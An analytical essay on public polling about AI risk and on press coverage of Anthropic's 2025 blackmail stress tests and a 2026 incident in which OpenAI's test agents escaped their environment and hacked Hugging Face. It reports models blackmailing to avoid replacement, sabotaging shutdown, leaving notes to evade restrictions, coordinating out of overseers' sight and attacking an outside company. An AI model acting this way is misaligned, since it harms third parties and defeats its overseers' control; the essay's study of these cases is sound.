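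Eom and colleagues found that about 42% of adults agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed and the rest took neither side. Most researchers who have watched models disable simulated oversight would disagree. Someone who believes this about today's chatbots can still fear a future system without contradicting themselves, but might not understand why companies run safety evaluations on current ones.

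### Surveys outside the United States

Concern about AI is lower in many other countries than in the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew, 2025) reports that in the median of 25 countries, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea. American polls therefore cannot represent the views of everyone a loss of control would affect.

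The *AI Monitor*, an international survey by Ipsos (2026), also measured general attitudes to AI. It found that 54% of respondents thought products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five. 49% agreed that AI's benefits to society outweighed its environmental costs. These results give little indication of whether people in Seoul or Rome would accept a small risk of losing control of AI in return for faster medical research.

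### Whether opinion is settled enough to guide policy

National poll percentages can stay the same from year to year while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many Americans gave inconsistent answers when asked the same political question again, and concluded that some had no real opinion on it. Pollsters can detect such changes only by interviewing the same people more than once.

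For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July. Their two answers on AI's expected impact on the United States were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, while random answers would put it near 0. The share expecting a negative impact hardly changed (42% and 39%). On new data centres in their own area, the correlation was lower, at 0.55, and opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Annenberg did not ask about loss of control. People have even less direct experience with that issue, so their opinions on it could be less stable.

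Party loyalty might move opinion too. The Rutgers researchers found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, although overall confidence had stayed at about 46%. The change of president in between is a plausible reason. Support for strict regulation remained high in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, which suggests that it depends less on who is in office.

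Polls show no clear public preference for who should regulate AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found voters split between the industry (28%), the states (26%) and Congress (24%). Annenberg asked a few months later whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the top choices. All three results may be accurate, since each pollster offered different options.

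A legislator could reasonably rely on these polls for a few broad conclusions. Large majorities want outside safety standards, distrust companies' own assurances and would accept slower development. Those answers recur across pollsters and, with some differences in strength, across parties. The polls are much less useful for deciding on a specific bill. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to standards "even if it slows down AI development", and almost none of these questions mention a specific harm from a slowdown, such as a later cancer treatment or a lead for China. None of them measures what chance of losing control people would accept, which is the value judgement that supporters of a public vote most want the public to make.

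Pollsters can help people understand questions about AI by giving them a short briefing first, as the Program for Public Consultation (2025) does. Its questionnaire on AI explains that some experts fear highly autonomous programs that "could become uncontrollable by humans", and that other experts disagree. The answers show what people would think after a briefing, but few voters will ever receive one.

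## How the 2025 blackmail tests were reported

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario. The finding quickly became international news. In June the company published a larger study that found similar behaviour in other companies' models. In May 2026 it reported training that cut this behaviour to about zero on similar tests. Anyone can compare the coverage with the original documents, which are public.

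### What Anthropic tested

In a test described in the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

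The testers had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The card called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and concluded that they did not amount to a major new risk. The 84% rate is compatible with "rare" because it applies only to a scenario designed to produce blackmail.

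Anthropic's June study, *Agentic misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers as "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the best-known setup, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex the same day, and that Kyle was having an affair. To close off alternatives, the researchers specified that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, though they never told any model to blackmail anyone.

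### What the percentages measured

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs of that setup, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 15 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. These figures are a poor basis for ranking companies, because the researchers developed the scenario on Claude models and did not search for scenarios that might have led the other models to misbehave.

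With 100 runs, chance alone would move the 96% figure by only a few points. Changing the setup moved it much further, as these results for Claude Opus 4 show.

| Setup | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only, by a system with the same goals | 86% |
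| Neither a conflict nor a threat | 0% |

The 96% is therefore the chance of blackmail *if* a model is in that particular situation. The chance in real use also depends on how often such a situation arises:

chance of blackmail = chance of the situation × chance of blackmail in that situation

If an email agent were put in Alex's position on one working day in a million, and then resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, as in the test, the chance of blackmail on any given working day would be 0.000001 × 0.96, or just under one in a million. With ten million such agents at work, that would mean nearly ten cases a day. The study measured only the 96% rate, and nobody knows how often agents end up in Alex's position.

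The second factor might also differ outside the laboratory. Anthropic noted that real workplaces offer more alternatives to blackmail than the test did. It added that the prompts put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use the affair simply because it was there. The company knew of no such blackmail in real use, and wrote that the research "in no way suggested" that models tend to blackmail people spontaneously.

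In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in about 59 of the 107 runs where it said the situation was real (55%), and in about 21 of the 324 where it said it was in a test (6.5%). The main experiment could therefore understate the risk, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its behaviour. The study shows that the safety training of the time did not rule out blackmail, even when the prompt forbade it, but it cannot establish how often an office using such a model should expect blackmail.

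### What the news reports kept and left out

Three articles from May covered the system card: BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) in Fortune. Fortune covered the larger study in Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). Fortune also ran Urbain's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP.

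| Article | Says the scenario was invented? | Says the options were restricted? | How often the model blackmailed | Limits on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, May | Yes | Yes | "Often" | Rare, and not a major new risk |
| Axios, May | Partly ("fictional emails") | No | "On multiple occasions" | Executives' assurances that the model is safe |
| Nolan, May | Yes | Yes | In "most" scenarios | Calls the test "highly contrived" |
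| Nolan, June | Yes | Yes | Figures for five models | Quotes the researchers' own caveats |
| Urbain, June | Not when describing the blackmail | No | Not stated | Happens only in extreme stress tests |

Readers who finished the BBC's article or either of Nolan's would have had a fair idea of the test. The AFP report was the most misleading. It began by saying Claude had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", as if the engineer were real, and a photo caption repeated the claim. The report didn't explain until much later that models do this only in deliberate stress tests, although Fortune's headline mentioned stress-testing.

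Axios did not mention that the model had no other way to avoid replacement, the omission that most changes the meaning of the result. It also quoted Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4 and found it trying to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes to future copies of itself. Axios ended the quotation just before Apollo's statement that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice".

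Nolan's June article wrongly gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate. Seven of the 16 models scored lower, four of them at 15% or less. Anthropic may have contributed to the mistake, because the first chart in its own article showed only five models, all at 79% or above, and the chart with all 16 came much further down.

The headlines left out more than the articles did. None of the three from May mentioned a test. The BBC's headline implied that telling the model about its removal was enough to cause blackmail, whereas the article explained that the model tended to plead its case when it could. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% figure in its headline without the conditions, then told readers that the figure "requires context". A headline can fit the forced choice, as the education company DeepLearning.AI showed with *Anthropic made LLMs choose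 between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*.

Some journalists attributed human emotions to the models. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". But Anthropic also used language that implied motive, writing of "deliberate strategic reasoning" and of models that "intentionally" chose harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a later experiment, used extracts from Anthropic's text to study how such wording affects readers.

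### Transparency or publicity

In the Fortune newsletter *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), Sharon Goldman noted that others had called the disclosure "scary" and "crazy", but she preferred to call it transparent. Anthropic had published a 120-page system card on the day it launched the model. Two months earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card weeks later. In April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. An Anthropic product manager told Goldman that publishing safety standards puts pressure on other laboratories to improve theirs.

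Critics think Anthropic benefits from frightening people. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused the company of turning Claude's bad behaviour into "fresh hype", and argued that an AI company can sell its own solution sooner if it presents a more threatening problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised Anthropic's safety policies more broadly. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of addressing harms from current chatbots.

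The way Anthropic released the finding offers evidence both for and against the view that it was publicity. In May the company promoted Opus 4 mainly for its coding and reasoning and put the blackmail result in a subsection of the system card, an unlikely place to advertise it. The June study looked more like publicity, with screenshots, a dramatic story and a summary stressing that rivals' models behaved the same way. That message helped Anthropic by making an embarrassment about Claude a problem for the whole industry. But its own model tied for the worst score, and few businesses would want an email agent known for blackmail. Goldman reported that some social media users said the test results made them trust both the model and the company less.

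A company can be honest and still gain from the attention, so its motives are weak evidence about whether the result is true. Anthropic published the code for the June experiments, so other researchers can check the finding without trusting the company. Its choice of what to test and publish is harder to check. Anthropic acknowledged that it discovered the behaviour through voluntary stress-testing, and outsiders cannot see which other tests a company ran or decided not to run.

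### Whether headlines punish the companies that disclose most

Suppose two companies have models that would behave identically, but one runs 20 difficult tests and publishes three alarming results while the other runs none. Only the first gets headlines about blackmail, so newspaper readers may conclude that its model is more dangerous, and other companies may learn to test or publish less. Goldman thought Anthropic's openness would likely have this effect. Goldman also objected to "salacious" headlines about AI gone "rogue", a word that became contentious a year later in coverage of OpenAI's escaped agents.

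The evidence that this happened is thin. Google's late model card and OpenAI's missing one both predate the blackmail headlines, so they cannot be a reaction to them. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a web page with regular safety test results. Anthropic published the larger study a month after the first headlines. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) said the company was trying to publish such reports more often, in addition to its system cards and regular risk reports. It described real rather than simulated actions, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

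However, Anthropic's disclosure is weak evidence that other companies would publish embarrassing test results, because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and has more to gain from disclosure than its competitors do. The absence of known cases of companies hiding results is not very reassuring either, since a company that quietly dropped an embarrassing test would leave no public trace.

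A company that doesn't publish its test results can still attract attention, because others can test its models once they are available. Anthropic tested its competitors' models in its June study. In the same week as Goldman's article, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. But outsiders usually get access only after a release, and they cannot see how a company uses a model internally. If every developer had to run the same tests and publish the results in the same form, a company would no longer attract attention just for being open, and journalists could compare its results with those of other developers.

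### Whether the press covered the follow-up

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause of the behaviour and tried several remedies, mostly on two older Claude models. They concluded that it came largely from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it had not taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools. The model seems to have treated the test scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction.

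The obvious remedy, training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also showed good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method was to train the model on chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This cut misbehaviour to about zero with a small fraction of the data.

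Kutasov and colleagues also warned that a good score can be misleading. Training a model on scenarios similar to the test improved its score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

At least six outlets reported the follow-up, and most led with science fiction as the explanation. Euronews' *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) compared the model to a reader who identifies too strongly with a character. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* gave similar accounts, though The Indian Express also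 explained the gap in training. Anthropic had itself emphasised this explanation in a social media post that traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil. Futurism objected that the company was blaming humanity for its own product. That criticism is fair to the post but not to the research, which attributed the behaviour mostly to Anthropic's training.

Mint's *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail* repeated the 96% figure as though it applied to "cases" in general, then reported that no model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward had blackmailed in the evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on close copies of the test, so its perfect score proves little. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are better evidence of improvement. In Germany, Bölling wrote more carefully in *Anthropic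 finds answer* that the company "claims to have found a solution".

Mint included Anthropic's caution that nobody has solved the problem of aligning highly intelligent AI. The caution was justified, because a later Anthropic study found agents altering records and hiding code changes in new simulations, even though results on the original blackmail test had improved greatly. Both "fixed" and the earlier "resorts to blackmail" were accurate only for the test, since the wider alignment problem remained unsolved and the blackmail finding didn't describe everyday use.

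### How typical the coverage was

Stories about AI systems defying their makers made up a small part of the news about AI's dangers in the years before the tests. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) identified 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some negative effect of AI. They used a language model to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

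| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses and election deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as sexual deepfakes) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category included human extinction, misaligned AI and loss of control leading to war, so loss of control alone must have had a smaller share. The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that reported harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles in the full sample. The ranking resembles the polls, in which more people worry about jobs than about losing control, but the similarity does not show whether the news shaped public opinion or followed it.

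Existential risks appeared in about 9% of articles in both Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region, and were least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), while left-leaning outlets paid more attention to the environment. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones on its economic and environmental effects. Americans' idea of AI risk may therefore depend partly on which news they read. Israeli and Indian outlets gave economic and environmental risks noticeably less space than outlets in the other four countries did.

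These percentages are approximate because the language model put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into clearly wrong categories, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often due to paywalls. Counting articles also ignores their prominence, even though one front-page story about blackmail may reach more people than 50 short items about privacy. Both samples end seven months before the system card for Opus 4, so they cannot show whether control risks took up a larger share of the news afterwards. But they make it hard to argue that warnings of catastrophe dominated AI coverage in the two years after ChatGPT's release, when most of the recent rise in American concern occurred.

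## How the 2026 Hugging Face incident was reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), an explainer for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 took part in the intrusion. Unlike the blackmail tests, the incident had a real victim. The public learned about it in stages over six weeks, and for most of that time OpenAI decided how much to reveal about its role.

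### What the public learned at each stage

Hugging Face published the first notice on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company said it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an "attacker" and suggests that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open one that had none. A reader would have taken this for misuse by criminals. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the incident in similar terms on 20 July, comparing it with earlier attacks in which people had used AI to write phishing emails.

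At this stage, Hugging Face controlled the information. It had good reason to publish quickly because its users needed to replace their access credentials. It also had a point to make about open models, the kind it distributes, and stressed that one had analysed the attack after commercial models refused to help.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Nobody had ordered the attack, although it had seemed that somebody had. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and disclosed that, for the test, it had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally but did not say when. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had failed to notice for days. OpenAI did not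 publish its own timeline until August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were in Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

Calls for a fuller account began almost at once. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report. OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement, according to Fortune (2026), although it had also contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised its own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*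 quotes a Reuters story in which three unnamed insiders described notes that an agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the attack.

The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published an independent one. The public then learned that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. An OpenAI team had seen some of this activity late that month, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI itself disclosed this, which is probably the most damaging fact about the company in the incident.

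The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. A summary in Ground News' *OpenAI Hugging Face Attack* mentions limited oversight and only two days with the dataset, which led the analysts to rely on AI agents to read it. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), an essay published three days after the reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that METR and Redwood examined the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Patel considers the later intrusion more worrying, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

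By September, outsiders were finding cases before OpenAI announced them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts that Reuters first reported an intrusion into a German wiki, and that independent researchers uncovered another at RubyGems, a library of software code. OpenAI confirmed both, though it called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". In July it had said publicly that it knew of nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but readers could no longer assume they were hearing about every case. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 others have asked it to preserve its records, so the company may not be able to decide alone what else becomes public.

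Explainers brought the August findings to people who would never read the two reports, which total nearly 130 pages, but some got details wrong. The Nation says all 1,200 agents coordinated the attack, when about 500 of them had only exchanged messages. Olson's (2026) column against exaggeration, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, dates the attacks on Hugging Face from May, when only the messaging had begun. Even the correct number of agents can mislead because, as Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single model. They were closer to one program running many times than to a crowd of different AIs that had agreed on a plan.

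### Where the word "rogue" came from

On 22 July the German broadcaster DW ran a story by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. NPR followed the next day with *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. PULSE's *Hugging Face breach* (2026), an automated summary of the coverage, shows that NBC News and The New York Times also used the word "rogue". OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain it. Journalists introduced the word, and DW attributed it to the company.

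OpenAI admitted to lowering the safeguards, which weakens one of the best-known criticisms of its statement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel sums up OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". OpenAI did not put it that way, but Klingebiel has a point, because the models do almost everything in the statement's account. They were "hyperfocused" on the test, went to "extreme lengths", and found and exploited weaknesses, while OpenAI appears mostly as the party that investigates and improves its defences. Even the statement's title describes OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners.

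Straight Arrow found that national media mostly kept this framing. CNBC's headline described the models as breaking out of their training environment, and ABC7's described OpenAI's technology as acting "on its own". Klingebiel attributes this to reporters on deadline reusing what a press release gives them. A headline such as "OpenAI lowered its models' safeguards for a test, and they hacked another company" would have included both facts and been no longer than many that appeared.

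Articles soon became more careful than the headlines, as they had with the blackmail tests. Scientific American explained that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted the security expert Alan Woodward, who said the agent had not really run amok. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the technology writer Karl Bode, who despises most coverage of AI, conceded that the tone had softened after about a week. The agents seem to have been persistent and quite clumsy. According to a BBC report that Bode cites, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that they took inefficient routes, repeated completed steps and produced incoherent text.

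### The case against "rogue AI"

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in an interview published by the AI Now Institute that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for skipping basic engineering precautions. She also argues that such talk presents the company's models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". There is better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

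The facts that OpenAI published do point to human failings. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents had no good way to give up. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, on computers that turned out to be poorly isolated, and took more than a week to notice what they were doing at Hugging Face. Cybernetic Forests lists much of this as evidence that the models were "off leash" rather than rogue, but it overstates the case by claiming that OpenAI switched off all their safety mechanisms and did not monitor them. The computer scientist Cal Newport also thought the main lesson was how reckless OpenAI had become. He said in July that nothing fundamentally surprising or scary had happened, before the public knew how many agents had cooperated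 or for how long.

The economist Christian Catalini worries that telling the wrong story about the incident will lead to the wrong solution. In a post quoted by Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Catalini writes that "The model did not want to escape" and attributes the incident to a race between laboratories, in which anything that slows a company down, including security, works against its strongest incentive. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* similarly warns that a choice of words can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. Only experiments on wording can show whether readers actually blame the company less.

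Critics mainly targeted Patel's essay, but it is a less clear example than they suggest. Patel opens with three "secret AI civilizations" and a "conspiracy", and compares one agent to Philip of Macedon, but also writes that AI training is "kinda sloppy", that OpenAI gave its models impossible tasks, and that the company seems to have been lazy about checking for cheating. Anyone who finished the essay would know that people had made serious mistakes, but those who saw only the opening lines, which circulated widely on social media, would have learned that humans were "in the dark" and not much about why.

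Khlaaf's second accusation is that the story flatters OpenAI's products. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, calls OpenAI's apology an advertisement, because a company that says its system accidentally hacked a real business is also telling people how capable that system is. She thinks OpenAI made the best of a crisis shortly before an expected sale of shares to the public, but not that it staged the incident. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI seemed to believe any publicity is good publicity.

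If the incident was publicity for OpenAI, it was expensive. Fortune (2026) called it a public relations crisis that was costing the company millions in computing for the investigation alone, though it noted that this may have come from the existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. OpenAI also withdrew the model most responsible and delayed some training. Customers had reason to be alarmed as well as impressed. Klonick quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist, asking why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Platformer accepts that a company might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubts that the gain outweighs the harm of appearing to have a model it cannot control. Investors may still have been impressed, which the figures above would not measure.

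### The case for describing agents by their aims

Patel replied to the essay. As Wright quotes the reply, Patel sees no value in avoiding the language of intention, motivation and collaboration when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without it. Olson quoted the passage nine days later with "difficult" in place of "impossible". The softer version is easier to defend, because Cybernetic Forests and others described the events without such language, though at greater length and with more technical vocabulary.

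Zvi Mowshowitz holds the stronger position, that treating AI agents as if they had human aims is the only way to reason about them, explain them to ordinary people or predict what they will do next. He accepts that a writer can overdo this, and he rejects the description of the agents as a hive mind, but he thinks doing too little of it is usually the bigger mistake. The blogger Sean Goedecke similarly argues that treating AIs as human-like is a better guide to predicting their behaviour than treating them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that only recombine the text they learned from, though he writes that both descriptions fit what the agents did.

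In early July, the agents' heavy use of a shared system caused an outage, and OpenAI's repair unintentionally erased their message board. By 8 July they had built a new one. If the messages had been an ordinary software fault, the repair might have ended the problem. Someone who thought of the agents as still trying to finish impossible tasks, and as having found that cooperation helped, would have expected them to look for another way to communicate.

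That supports describing agents by their aims, but it does not justify everything in Patel's essay. Stuart Russell told PolitiFact that the attack was in essence no different from a chess program beating him at chess, "just a program pursuing its objectives". A player can predict the program's moves quite well by assuming that it wants to trap the queen. Assuming that it is also delighted or brave does not improve the predictions. Patel uses both kinds of description, saying that agents are "giddy with excitement" as well as trying to reach a goal, and most of the critics' best examples are of emotional language. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes AI will never be conscious, fears that such language could persuade people that AI systems have experiences and deserve legal rights. Describing an agent's aims carries less of that risk, though probably still some.

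Attributing the wrong aim to the agents also leads to wrong predictions. "Rogue" suggests that they were rebelling, but they were after the answers to a test. A rebel might stop if its grievance disappeared, or attack its makers first, and neither prediction would have helped OpenAI's security team much. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor whom Bode quotes, stresses that the agents pursued the objective they had been given further than their operators expected. But his description leaves out that they exceeded their instructions, and that some went ahead after writing in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that in some sense the AI was only doing as it was told, but argues that this is what misalignment looks like and that denying it misses the point.

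People inside the industry use this language too, which complicates the idea that it is a public relations device. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was disturbed by the agents' "selflessness", meaning that some gave up their own chances to help the group. The Blaze's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher known as Roon considered "agent civilization" a correct term. The agents' training offers a plainer explanation for the selflessness. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and copies of one model could be expected to carry the same habits into a new situation. Clark's word is still useful in practice, because agents that work for a group may carry on when somebody stops one of them.

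### Which remedy follows

Klonick's main objection to the "rogue" story is that it leads legislators to the wrong law. If the problem is a machine too powerful to contain, the obvious remedies are a shutdown switch, a limit on capabilities or a ban. Within days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring large developers to be able to shut down their systems, and the campaign group ControlAI had renewed its call for a ban on superintelligence. Klonick prefers remedies suited to a company that cut corners: liability for harm to others, independent audits, compulsory incident reports and security standards for internal tests. She notes that most existing and proposed rules do not apply to models used only inside a company, which is where this incident began. She also warns that a poor choice could last, because replacing a rule is harder than starting from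 nothing. Website cookie notices, for example, survive although they achieve little.

Others concluded that companies need to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues for a coordinated slowdown in capabilities, preferably led by government. It adds that there is little point in one company stopping alone, which by its estimate would slow the field by less than 10%.

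The two descriptions are compatible. Better isolation would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. They also would not have reached it if they had stopped when a task proved impossible, or when they considered in their reasoning whether they had permission. Both failures were necessary for the incident, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real one. Platformer similarly argues that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave and do not fully control them.

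Saying that an agent has aims need not excuse its owner either. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper took care, because the animal acts by itself. Hutchins pointed out that the US hacking offence, by contrast, depends on knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have known. If courts apply that standard to agents, a company could escape punishment because nobody there intended the attack. Legislators could close the gap with a rule like the one for animals, without having to settle whether an AI can want anything.

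The remedies also depend on each other. A shutdown switch would not have helped Hugging Face between 11 and 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI had realised there was something to shut down. A switch needs the monitoring and reporting that Klonick recommends. Liability is a weak remedy for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. OpenAI's plans draw on both descriptions. They include stronger isolation, more monitoring, changes to training and, "when needed", slower work on capabilities, although the company would decide when slowing down is needed.

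The two sides still disagree about whether good engineering can contain much more capable models. Klonick writes that someone left the door open and that Congress should regulate the door. But the failure of a badly run test does not show whether a well-run one would have contained the agents. They relied partly on weaknesses that the software's makers had not known about, which suggests that ordinary diligence might not have been enough. Mowshowitz responds to people who call the incident predictable by arguing that if everyone expected it, everyone should expect worse from stronger models trained in the same way.

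Opinions also differ on how close this came to disaster. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was not loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents without extreme cost once it noticed them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is an impression with no calculation behind it, but she had seen more of the evidence than most critics of the "rogue" story had.

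### Too many headlines or too few

Cybernetic Forests complains of "hundreds of breathless headlines about 'rogue AI'", and Bode complains of a huge news cycle that helped OpenAI. Mowshowitz, however, complains that the August reports got too little coverage. He expected banner headlines but found mostly brief, low-key items, and nothing new from The New York Times on the METR report.

There seem to be only two counts of the coverage, both partial and both for August. PULSE's *OpenAI releases sweeping report on Hugging Face AI agent hack* (2026) had found four articles from four sources. Three were news organisations (Reuters, Axios and CNBC), and the fourth was METR, which had written one of the reports. Ground News grouped nine articles on the August findings. These counts show that there was some coverage, but they are only weak evidence that it was thin, because both services rely on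 automated matching that may miss articles that describe the story differently, and PULSE made its count while the story was still spreading. For July, PULSE names four large outlets but gives no total against which to check the "hundreds".

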